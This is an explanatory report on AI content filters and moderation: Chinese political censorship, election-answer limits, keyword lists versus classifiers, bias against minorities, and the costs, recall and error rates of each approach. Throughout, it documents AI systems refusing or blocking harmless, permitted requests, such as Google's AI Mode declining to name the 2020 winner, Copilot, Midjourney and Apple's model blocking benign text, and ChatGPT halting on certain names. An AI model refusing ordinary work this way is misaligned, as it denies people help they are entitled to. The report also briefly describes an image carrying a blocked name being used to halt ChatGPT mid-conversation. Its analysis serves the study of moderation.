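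Comparing models from different countries helps to remove such cases. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the political questions, while the Western models refused at most 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

A Chinese model might still be more cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) allows for this by comparing four models from each country on 58 pairs of political and non-political prompts of similar severity. Suppose the Chinese models refused 60% of the political prompts and the American ones 10%, a gap of 50 points. If the gap on the non-political prompts were 10 points, general caution could explain 10 of the 50 points, and the other 40 would be specific to politics.

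With only eight models, a difference could easily arise by chance. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight "Chinese", and the researchers check how many of these labellings would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Even if only the real labelling did, the probability would be 1 in 70, or 1.4%, so this test cannot give very strong evidence.

### Election questions outside China

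American companies have restricted political answers too, mainly to avoid giving voters wrong information. In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit its Gemini chatbot's answers about elections. It later extended the limits to other products, including the AI summaries above its search results. Microsoft's chatbot also declined election questions.

Google's filters affected more than questions about voting. When Noels and colleagues tested Gemini with its default safety settings, it returned far more error messages than any other model. It refused most often when the politician came from the United States or another developed country. Its refusal rates were similar in all six languages tested, whereas GPT-4o and Claude refused more often in Chinese, and two Russian models refused most often in Russian. The models date from 2024 and the prompts asked about politicians in general,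 so the results are only indirect evidence about election questions.

The restrictions have since loosened. Ahead of the American midterm elections of November 2026, Richardson (2026), a Google vice president, announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the company was adding election tools to Gemini and to AI Mode, its search engine's chatbot. The non-profit Democracy Works supplied official polling-place data, as it described in *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT uses data from the same organisation. Anthropic's Claude shows a banner linking to Democracy Works, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

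States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how chatbots answer voters' questions, found that Google's AI stopped writing summaries around 2 February 2026 and gave only lists of links. The change seemed to affect election questions more than others. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that this happened in the browser's incognito mode. When asked why, the AI replied that the change was meant to improve accuracy, but a chatbot's explanation of its own filters isn't good evidence, because the model may have no information about the systems around it.

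Bickerton (2026) reported in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that, a week before the midterms, Google's AI Mode named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections. For 2020, which Trump lost and claims was rigged, it referred users to official results instead of naming a winner. Google blamed a "technology gap", and the problem seems to have been fixed within a day or so.

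The evidence suggests that the model could have answered. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, got the correct result from the Gemini app on the same day. Molloy (2026) collected other tests in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* AI Mode answered normally for people connecting through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. A journalist in Britain also got the answer until she made her connection appear American. A restriction that depends on the user's location probably comes from a filter or from instructions that the service adds to the prompt, although, as Molloy points out, nobody outside Google can check this.

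Answering election questions has its own risks. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting in one study were incomplete or outdated. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that some chatbots recommended candidates. A company can reasonably decline to guess where someone's polling station is. But refusing to say who won the 2020 election prevents no mistakes, because the answer won't change, and it makes the company look partisan.

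### Warnings and suspensions

A service can show a warning instead of blocking what its filter flags. Qwen and Baidu-Chat sometimes displayed a warning and left the answer on the screen. Warnings suit doubtful cases because a mistaken warning harms the user much less than a mistaken block.

China's national standard also requires a stronger measure, such as suspension, for users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. Providers now choose the limit, but an older rule set it at five such prompts in a day. Under that rule, an inaccurate filter could often suspend harmless users. The filter in the first section's example wrongly blocked 4 in every 90 harmless prompts, so someone who sent 50 harmless prompts a day would reach five wrong blocks on about 7% of days, or once a fortnight. This assumes errors are spread evenly among users, but a nurse who asks about bleeding all day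 would reach the limit far more often than someone asking for recipes.

Suspension matters more in China because many services require a mainland phone number, which is linked to the owner's identity card. A suspended user can't open another account with just a new email address. The standard doesn't limit how long a suspension may last, but it requires a way to complain and a deadline for dealing with complaints, which might help the nurse.

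Under TC260's standard, assessors check compliance by reading the provider's technical documents, confirming that it has published its suspension rule and interviewing its monitoring staff. They don't have to measure how many suspended users had done anything wrong.

### Lists on phones and computers

When a model runs on the user's device, prompts and answers may never reach the company's servers, so the keyword checks that the standard requires have to run in a safety module on the device.

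The standard mentions both keywords and classifiers for prompts sent to an online service, but only keyword lists for devices. Size may be one reason. A list of 10,000 terms, each ten Chinese characters long, takes up about 300 kilobytes, less than a typical photo, whereas a classifier would have to share the phone's memory with the main model.

A phone that stays offline keeps its old keyword list, so a term newly added in Beijing won't affect it until it reconnects. The module must also keep safety logs and either upload them when the device is online or let someone export them. A user who chose an offline model for privacy could still leave a record of what the filter caught.

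Assessors check that these mechanisms exist, including the updates and logs. The standard has no separate test of how well the list works on a device, where there may be no second filter to catch what it misses.

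## Harmless content that is blocked

In June 2025, a developer writing a Mac app found that Apple's on-device language model wouldn't process the file name F_SEEL_SEX1S.wav, which includes the name of a microphone, the SEX1S. *FoundationModels Content Sanitizer Blocking Legitimate Text Processing* (2025), the developer's post on Apple's forum, says that other product codes and serial numbers also set off the filter.

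This block looks like a keyword list matching "sex" inside a longer string, as "kill" matches "skills". But the error message mentioned a "Sanitizer model", which suggests a classifier. Classifiers can make the same mistake because they usually split text into fragments of words, and "SEX" could have been one of them.

Both kinds of filter block harmless content for similar reasons. The text contains something that often appears in harmful content, and the filter gives too little weight, or none, to the rest.

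### Ordinary words with a bad reputation

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, had a list of 1,170 forbidden words in 2021. GitHub stored them as hashes, codes that are easy to calculate from a word but hard to turn back into one, but anyone can test a guess by hashing a word and looking for the result in the list. NYU's *Banned* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues found "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" on the list, along with offensive terms. Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment.

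Programmers complained that Copilot stopped working when their code contained "gender" or "sex". In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub, someone in the fashion industry pointed out that software for selling clothes has to record both age and gender. Other programmers had trouble with the prefix "trans_", which they used for transactional data. They blamed a list of banned words, and the behaviour fits that explanation.

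Filters also block harmless requests that contain medical words. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) reported that in early 2023 the image generator Midjourney banned "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix", "sperm" and other words for the reproductive system. The ban stopped Julia Rockwell, a data analyst, from making a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reported that Midjourney allowed "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope" but not "speculum" or "condom". OpenAI's DALL-E 2 rejected a request for abortion pills in the style of Matisse.

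Midjourney did have a reason for the ban, because an innocent prompt could lead to a shocking picture. When Rockwell switched to the British spelling "gynaecological", which wasn't on the list, the model produced nudity and injuries that had nothing to do with medicine. So the list blocked the gift for the biologist but still let through the kind of image it was meant to prevent. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Intercept that he was testing a system that wouldn't rely on banned words.

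Filters can block news reports and diaries because they describe real violence. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer trying to summarise news said that the filter rejected any article about someone dying. Another said it blocked a journal entry because the entry discussed a violent crime against a friend. A third, working on camping advice, reported failures on more than half of all prompts, including questions about purifying water. People who post in such a thread are generally those with problems, so that figure is weak evidence of Apple's overall error rate.

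One test version of Apple's software blocked the question "What is the capital of France?" The developer who reported this found that the question failed for several real countries but worked for the fictional Gondor and Westeros, and guessed that real country names were setting off a filter for politics. The next version answered the question about France.

Replacing a filter with model refusals doesn't by itself prevent these mistakes, because safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to the harmful requests used in training, which also contain innocent wording that the model can learn to refuse. If many of them asked for a "step-by-step guide", for instance, the model might become more likely to refuse a request for a guide to baking bread. The researchers found that the harmless requests a model refused were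 closer to this innocent wording, in the model's internal representation, than the ones it accepted.

### People with the wrong name

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error and ended the conversation instead. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names that had the same effect.

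| Name | Who he is | Possible reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | He threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been in prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | He had written about getting ChatGPT to delete his data |
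| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | Unknown |
| David Faber | Unclear | Unknown |

The names worked normally in OpenAI's developer interface, so the block came from a filter around ChatGPT, not from the model's training. OpenAI removed the block on the name David Mayer and told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name. That explanation covered only Mayer. The reasons in the table are mostly inferences, as Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* points out. Zittrain had no idea why he was on the list.

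Blocking Hood's name made some sense if OpenAI couldn't reliably stop the model from falsely accusing him of crimes. But it also stopped ChatGPT from telling the true story, in which Hood was the whistleblower. A name filter also affects everyone who shares the name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

The filter also let strangers interrupt people's conversations with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, wrote "David Mayer" faintly on a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica suggested that a website could use a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

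In 2026, a developer building a snooker app on test versions of Apple's software found that "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request about a snooker player, set off the safety filter. The developer described the problem in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. Presumably the surname triggered the filter because of its association with Donald Trump. An exception for the player's full name would fix this case, but only Apple could add it.

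Companies also block names on purpose. Nover reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Midjourney had begun to block images of Joe Biden, then president, and Donald Trump. The block would prevent harmless cartoons of either man as well as fake photographs.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 answers a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its output filter catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The second column of figures shows what happens if the filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless answers and still catches 80% of the harmful ones.

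| | 1% of harmless answers flagged | 0.1% of harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| All flags | 10,790 | 1,799 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 44.5% |

About 13 out of every 14 flags from the first filter are wrong. The second filter flags a tenth as many harmless answers, but more than half of its flags are still wrong. For 90% of its flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless answers.

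Even if the first filter caught all 1,000 harmful answers, its precision would rise only from 7.4% to 9.1%, because it would still wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones.

A company might reasonably accept a 1% chance of blocking any given harmless answer, especially if the user can ask again. But some users will have far more harmless answers blocked than others.

### Blocking the people a list should protect

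A keyword list meant to block discrimination will contain slurs, and perhaps the ordinary names of the groups those slurs target. Members of these groups use the same words to describe themselves, report abuse and argue with their abusers. Some also use reclaimed slurs among themselves as signs of pride or friendship. A filter that checks only for listed words will block all of these uses.

Classifiers also block harmless content. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The table shows their results for two collections of online comments, one with mostly long texts and one with short ones. Perspective is a service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary.

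| Service | Long: harmless flagged | Long: harmful missed | Short: harmless flagged | Short: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Perspective wrongly flagged only 3.3% of the harmless long comments, the best result in the table. Even at that rate, if 0.1% of content were harmful, as in the example above, only about 2% of flagged comments would be harmful. The tests used some service versions from 2023, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, such large differences between two sets of comments are a good reason to distrust any single error rate a company advertises.

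The researchers also tested whether the services reacted to the names of groups by swapping only the words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority, such as "gay" with "straight". Words for LGBTQ people raised the average hate score at every service, while words for Latino people mostly lowered it slightly. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. In another test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

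Hartmann and colleagues' data suggest how a classifier could learn to treat "gay" as a warning sign. In the collection of short comments, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for minorities were hate speech, so a classifier trained on such a collection would have good statistical grounds for associating those words with hate. It could then block a question to a chatbot about how to tell your parents you are gay, because abusive posts often contain the same word.

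Newer screening models show a similar pattern. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of them on web sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of the sentences about transgender people and 43.6% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 56.5% of the sentences about women and 42.1% of those about men. The other two models also flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often.

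Some of this difference may arise because the models reacted to sexual vocabulary as well as to the people mentioned. Shutterstock's word list, which is mostly sexual, also matched more of the sentences about transgender people (76.8% against 48.5%). The presence of sexual vocabulary would not make the blocks correct, since sex education and health advice also use it.

#### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are harder, because even members of the targeted group disagree about them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word for women. They asked 21 people from the affected communities to judge the posts, including whether each writer was using the word in a reclaimed sense. Agreement among the annotators was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the b-word, on a scale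 where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The annotators also said whether they would report each post if the writer belonged to the group, and then if the writer didn't. For the n-word and the anti-gay slur, Perspective's scores were closer to their answers about outsiders, so in effect it scored group members' posts as if outsiders had written them.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then ran the same posts through Perspective and eight newer systems. The newer systems' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30 on a similar scale. For the n-word, nearly all scored below zero. WildGuard, a screening model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three words. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both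 after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt.

These results are bad, but the test was nearly impossible. The "correct" answer was the majority view of people who barely agreed with each other. They had been asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a filter usually can't determine from a single post. WildGuard was also built to screen requests to chatbots, and the researchers had to treat its "harmful" label as if it meant "derogatory". Even so, these problems don't excuse a filter that blocks every reclaimed use.

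#### Dialect

Filters can also block harmless text because of its dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even though the writers never mentioned their race. The word list that Google applied to C4 similarly removed a disproportionate amount of such text from training data. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that dialect also causes failures in the safety filters of image generators. People who write in their own dialect may therefore have to switch to standard English to get an image.

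### Finding wrong blocks

The simplest way to find harmless content that a filter has blocked is to collect complaints. Apple apologised to the developers in its forum thread and asked them to send in any harmless prompts that had been blocked, along with their language settings, because the filter varies by region. Companies that rely on complaints will mostly hear from people who understand what happened, such as developers who see an error code. An ordinary user may only see an app that doesn't work.

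A company can test a new keyword by reading a random sample of the items it matches. Once the filter is blocking, the same check also finds errors that nobody reports. Sorting the blocked items by the word that matched makes the sample more useful, since one bad entry on a keyword list can cause hundreds of wrong blocks. For reclaimed slurs, the company would also need several reviewers from the community that reclaimed the word, and should expect them to disagree.

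Developers can catch errors before users do by running a fixed set of harmless prompts after every update. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer described requests that had worked for weeks but started failing around the release of Apple's iOS 26.5. The developer found out from customers. Each test prompt needs several runs, because another developer got different results from identical requests on iOS 27.

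The company also has to decide how many failures to accept. A model could refuse 5% of legitimate questions and still pass China's test, but at that rate it would refuse 49,950 of the harmless requests in the example each day.

A service can do well on harmless prompts by blocking nothing, so a test of overblocking should include harmful prompts too. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models handle questions about biological research, has 141 prompts in its main set and a separate control set of 15 that any model should refuse. The researchers ran each control prompt five times on 19 models. If a model answers everything in the main set, the control results show whether it also answers prompts it should refuse.

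### Repairs and their price

The safest way to unblock harmless content is to add narrow exceptions. An exception for "Judd Trump" or "SEX1S" would let through almost nothing harmful. Deleting an entry is riskier if people also use the word to get harmful results. If Midjourney had deleted "cervix" from its list in 2023, some users would have typed it to make pornography. The company could have accepted the word and still blocked those images by checking finished pictures, although it would have had to pay to generate them.

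Raising a classifier's threshold reduces wrong blocks for all kinds of content. Hartmann and colleagues found signs that badly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors in their tests. On the short comments, OpenAI's service scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 87% of the time, yet it flagged 41.1% of the harmless ones. A higher threshold would have let many of those through, but the service would also have missed more hateful comments than the 8.9% it already missed.

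A second, more careful check can work better. Suppose the company in the base-rate example sends its 10,790 flagged answers to a slower classifier, which clears 90% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. That leaves 999 wrong flags and 760 correct ones, so precision rises from 7.4% to about 43%. However, the company misses 40 more harmful answers a day, and about 1% of all answers are delayed.

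Apple offers developers a setting that relaxes the filter for tasks such as summarising. This is sensible for a news app, since the user already has the article and a summary adds little danger. The setting allowed the snooker app's requests about Judd Trump when the app asked for plain text. But it doesn't apply to structured output, such as a player's name and date of birth in separate fields, so those requests were still blocked.

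Some models screen posts against a written policy, which can be reworded. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation to the policy of ShieldGemma, one such model from Google. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. However, its estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers concluded that the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, and would probably miss more real abuse. Adding definitions to the prompts of two other models, Llama 3 and WildChat, made their results worse.

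*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) recommends looking at cues in the surrounding text instead of treating slurs as keywords, and suggests involving members of the affected communities in checking the rules. The researchers also tried telling models about the speaker's identity. Relying on this in a live service would be risky, because anyone who wanted to post abuse could claim to belong to the affected group.

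## Harmful content that gets through

Streamers on Twitch, a live video site, can screen their viewers' public chat with AutoMod, a machine-learning filter. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent it more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, using private streams so that nobody else would see them. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments.

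In the researchers' tests, AutoMod behaved much like a keyword list, though it may be a classifier. A language model found no swear words in 89.8% of the comments AutoMod missed. When the researchers took 110 missed comments that contained no slurs and replaced the ordinary name of each group with a slur, AutoMod blocked all 110.

Real Twitch chat may be easier to screen than these collections, one of which was designed to fool classifiers. But people can do harm in several ways without using a listed word.

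### Harm in ordinary words

A sentence can be hateful without containing an insulting word. "I always count the spoons after a left-handed guest goes home" implies that left-handed people steal, and the same sentence about a religious minority would be hate speech. A keyword list containing "thief" would miss it, and adding "spoons" would mostly block harmless text such as recipes. Sarcasm causes similar problems. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports that two models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified the tweet "Keep up the good work, losers" as harmless.

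False claims are often worded even more plainly. "The museum is closed on Mondays" could be right or wrong, and a filter would need the museum's opening hours to tell which. Moderation filters generally don't attempt this. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of such filters, didn't check whether the dangerous claims in its test answers were true, because the filters' task is to classify intent and type of content.

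Harm can also build up over several messages. A user may ask a series of questions whose answers are harmless separately but harmful together. AutoMod would miss this because it judges each message alone. When Shukla and colleagues sent it 100 hateful comments, it blocked 35, and it blocked the same 35 when they mixed those comments with 100 harmless ones. The comments were unrelated to each other, so the test doesn't measure how often harm builds up in real conversations.

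A keyword list misses new slang until someone updates it. If pupils start calling homework "broccoli", a list containing "homework" won't match, and by the time a teacher adds "broccoli" the pupils may be using another word. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes a way to update lists of hateful terms automatically and use them as input to a classifier. The best version classified 85% of posts correctly. Some users also avoid listed words on purpose, which is a problem for services with simple filters. Ablove and colleagues found that five Chinese chatbots still relied on "traditional, dated blocking strategies".

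An English keyword list won't match "gwaith cartref", which is Welsh for "homework", and many languages have few ready-made lists to copy. For *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) collected 11,310 English, 3,749 French and 965 Greek words that the online dictionary Wiktionary labels as derogatory or offensive. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled posts in 15 African languages, reports that some parts of the Global South have no moderation at all, while in others platforms censor harmless posts by matching keywords out of context.

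Pictures and sound can change the meaning of the words that go with them. A photo of a burnt cake captioned "Chef of the year" is a joke at the cook's expense, but a text filter receives only the caption, which reads as praise. A transcript of someone saying "lovely weather" in a thunderstorm leaves out both the tone of voice and the sound of the storm. Filters that can read images still perform worse on them than on text. ResponseGuard, the model presented in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), had a recall of 87.1% on text and 81.9% on images. Its precision fell further, from 81.7% to 67.7%.

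### How much each kind of filter catches

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services on the more explicit comments described in the previous section and on two collections of mostly implicit hate. ToxiGen is largely machine-written sentences about minorities, and SBIC contains real posts with stereotypes. Shukla and colleagues used different samples from the same collections, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others.

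| Filter | ToxiGen: hateful caught | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful caught | SBIC: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48.1% | 7.2% | 74.9% | 12.9% |
| Google Cloud | 64.5% | 39.1% | 77.6% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 36.1% | 16.4% | 58% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 66.8% | 5.6% | 46.6% | 9% |
| Perspective | 24.6% | 1.2% | 45% | 21.8% |
| AutoMod | 7% | 2% | 19% | 9% |

Perspective caught 79.1% of the explicit hate in long comments but only 24.6% of the hate in ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate. Part of this gap comes from its threshold. Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful ToxiGen sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences. AutoMod has less to gain from a stricter setting. On another collection of implicit hate, moving from its mildest filtering level to its strictest raised the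 share of hate it caught from 5.3% to 6.4%.

Liartis and colleagues compared a word list with a language model more directly. They chose 1,600 tweets in English, French and Greek, and three people judged whether each was hateful. One part of their system looked for listed terms, in any grammatical form, and asked a language model whether the writer was using them offensively. The other part had the model read the whole tweet without a list. The combined system flagged a tweet if either part did. The table shows recall with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's model from early 2025.

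| Language | Terms in the list | List | Language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,904 | 29% | 76% | 89% |
| French | 1,644 | 29% | 86% | 91% |
| Greek | 288 | 30% | 87% | 92% |

The English list had more than 13 times as many terms as the Greek one but performed no better. The tweets came from different collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of list size. Still, it suggests that a few common words account for most of a list's matches. This is another reason to doubt that a minimum of 10,000 keywords is a good indicator of a list's quality.

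The list also caught hate speech the model missed. In English, adding it raised recall by 13 percentage points and lowered precision only from 93% to 92%. The gain is surprisingly large, since a large model should know English insults well. Part of the reason may be that the researchers' definition of hate speech includes derogatory terms even when the writer isn't attacking anyone. The list helped a smaller model more, raising its recall in French from 53% to 73%.

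Implicit hate remains hard for language models too. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) tested six systems on a collection of mainly implicit hate. Accuracy ranged from 65.5% for a method based on word statistics to 75.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. But none of the six reached 50% on macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each category and then averages those scores, so a system can't do well by ignoring rare categories.

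The results are worse in some languages. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested five small open models on Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. Without extra training, their recall, averaged over hateful and harmless posts, was between 49% and 56%; random guessing would give 50%. Extra training doesn't always help. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, extra training made models' flags more precise but lowered overall performance in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. Larger and newer models would probably do better in all these languages, but a company that checks every message may not want to pay for them.

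Waibl and colleagues reported much better scores than any of these after testing filters on 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The best filter, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. But the researchers had deliberately left out borderline cases. With only 300 harmless prompts tested, the filter's true error rate on such prompts could also still be as high as about 1%. In the previous section's example, a filter with that error rate had a precision of only 7.4%.

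### Should companies replace their lists?

The main argument for replacing keyword lists is recall, the share of harmful content that a filter catches. On the tweets, the language model found 2.5 to 3 times as much hate speech as the list. It can also follow instructions that a list can't express, such as allowing a news report to quote a slur.

Language models are also easier to adapt than traditional classifiers, because staff can rewrite the rule. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) also gave two newer models, Jev and Laya, similar cases that moderators had already decided. If this worked, staff could correct a miss by adding it to the collection of past cases. Jev generally became better at choosing the rule a post had broken. Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

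Defenders of lists can reply that the replacements also make mistakes, as the scores on implicit hate show, and cost more per item, but the cost argument is weaker than it used to be. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) measured what each of seven language models would charge to check 1,000 messages of 1,000 bytes, or about 1,000 characters of English. The price ranged from 3 cents with Google's Gemma 3, which was cheaper than Amazon's classifier, to $4.45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Video is more expensive, and *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that the pictures accounted for most of the cost.

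Delay is a bigger problem, at least for models that reason before they answer. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds to return a result, while the reasoning model it was compared with took about ten seconds. *GMP* (2026) suggests using mid-sized models for most routine traffic, because the strongest ones may be too slow and expensive to check everything in real time.

Language models can explain their decisions fluently, but not always reliably. In Liartis and colleagues' study, annotators rated the content of Claude's explanations 4.24 out of 5 on average in English and 3.35 in Greek. When the system had wrongly flagged a tweet, it tended to add irrelevant details to justify the decision. Someone appealing against a block might find the single word matched by a keyword list more useful, because that word is the real reason for the block.

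A model's verdicts can also change. *Digital Guardians* (2025) ran GPT-4o three times with the same instructions on 1,592 comments from German newspapers, and the totals differed by only a handful of verdicts. Switching models makes a bigger difference. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a study at Pinterest, found that recall differed by at least ten percentage points between individual models. It therefore recommends retesting after every model update.

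The table brings these figures together. They come from different tests, so small differences between columns mean little.

| | Keyword list or patterns | Specialised classifier | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 checks | free at Amazon | $0.15 at Amazon; $0.13 for Qwen3Guard, or $0.004 in batches (Waibl and colleagues) | $0.03 to $4.45 (*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper*) |
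| Time per check | about 0.0002 seconds (*Redacting Personal Data* (2026)) | 0.07 seconds (*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*) to 0.19 seconds (Waibl and colleagues) | 0.6 to 13 seconds (*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper*) |
| Recall | 29% to 30% of hateful tweets (Liartis and colleagues) | 25% to 67% of ToxiGen (Hartmann and colleagues); 95% of clearly harmful prompts (Waibl and colleagues) | 76% to 87% of hateful tweets (Liartis and colleagues); 93% to 94% of clearly harmful prompts (Waibl and colleagues) |
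| Correction | edit the list; takes effect in about five minutes at Microsoft | may need new labels and retraining (Mazzoni and Failla) | rewrite the rule or add examples, then retest |

The time for patterns comes from a study of personal data, where they did much better than they do on hate speech, presumably because an email address has a more predictable form. They matched 88.9% of the details the researchers wanted to remove.

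These figures support adding a model to a keyword list more than removing the list. A list costs almost nothing to run, and in the tests on tweets it caught hate speech that a large model missed. But it shouldn't be used to select which posts the model checks. That design worked for the biology papers in the section on training data because a document about growing viruses almost always contains technical terms. With hate speech, a list that matched only 30% of the hateful posts would keep the other 70% from reaching the model.

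### Finding the misses

The harmful answers a filter misses are scattered among everything else it lets through. In the previous section's example, a filter checked 1,000,000 answers, caught 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones and left 989,210 answers unflagged. The 200 harmful answers it missed made up about 0.02% of the unflagged ones.

The most dependable way to find misses is to read a random sample of unflagged items. To find ten misses at this rate, a company would have to read about

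10 ÷ 0.0002 = 50,000 items.

A sample of 50,000 items would contain ten misses on average, and between 5 and 17 about 96% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least ten, the company would need to read roughly 78,500 items.

The result would also give only a rough estimate of the filter's recall. If the sample contained 10 misses, the company would correctly conclude that the filter caught about 80% of harmful answers. But a sample of the same filter's output could by chance contain 5 misses, which would give an estimate of 89%, or 17, which would give 70%.

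Pinterest reduces the amount of reading by favouring posts that many people have seen and posts that a classifier scores as risky. It corrects for this in the calculation, so a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk scores increased the share of violating posts in the samples by 6 to 11.4 times. With the same improvement, the company in the example would have to read 4,400 to 8,300 items to find ten misses. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because many misses are items that a classifier has scored as safe. Pinterest gives every post some chance of selection, including those with low scores.

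A language model can read the sample first, but its false alarms can easily outnumber the real misses. If it wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless items as harmful, it would flag about 50 of them in the sample of 50,000, along with the ten real misses, and people would have to check all 60. This is still much less work than reading everything, and Pinterest reports that using language models cut the cost of labelling by around 95%.

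A second model can also reveal categories of content that a filter doesn't cover. Stranisci and colleagues ran three screening models on 257,210 web sentences that none of their training-data filters had flagged. Each model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. More than two thirds of the flags from one model, Llama Guard, concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters weren't designed to detect. Nobody confirmed that all these sentences were harmful, so the flags are leads to investigate and can't all be counted as misses.

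User reports cost less to collect, but they are a poor measure of how much harmful content gets through. At Pinterest, the amount of violating content that people saw was only weakly related to the number of confirmed reports. Some people don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. This problem is likely to be worse for chatbots, where the only person who sees a dangerous answer is often the one who asked for it. Reports should work better for answers that upset the user, such as an insult in reply to a question about homework.

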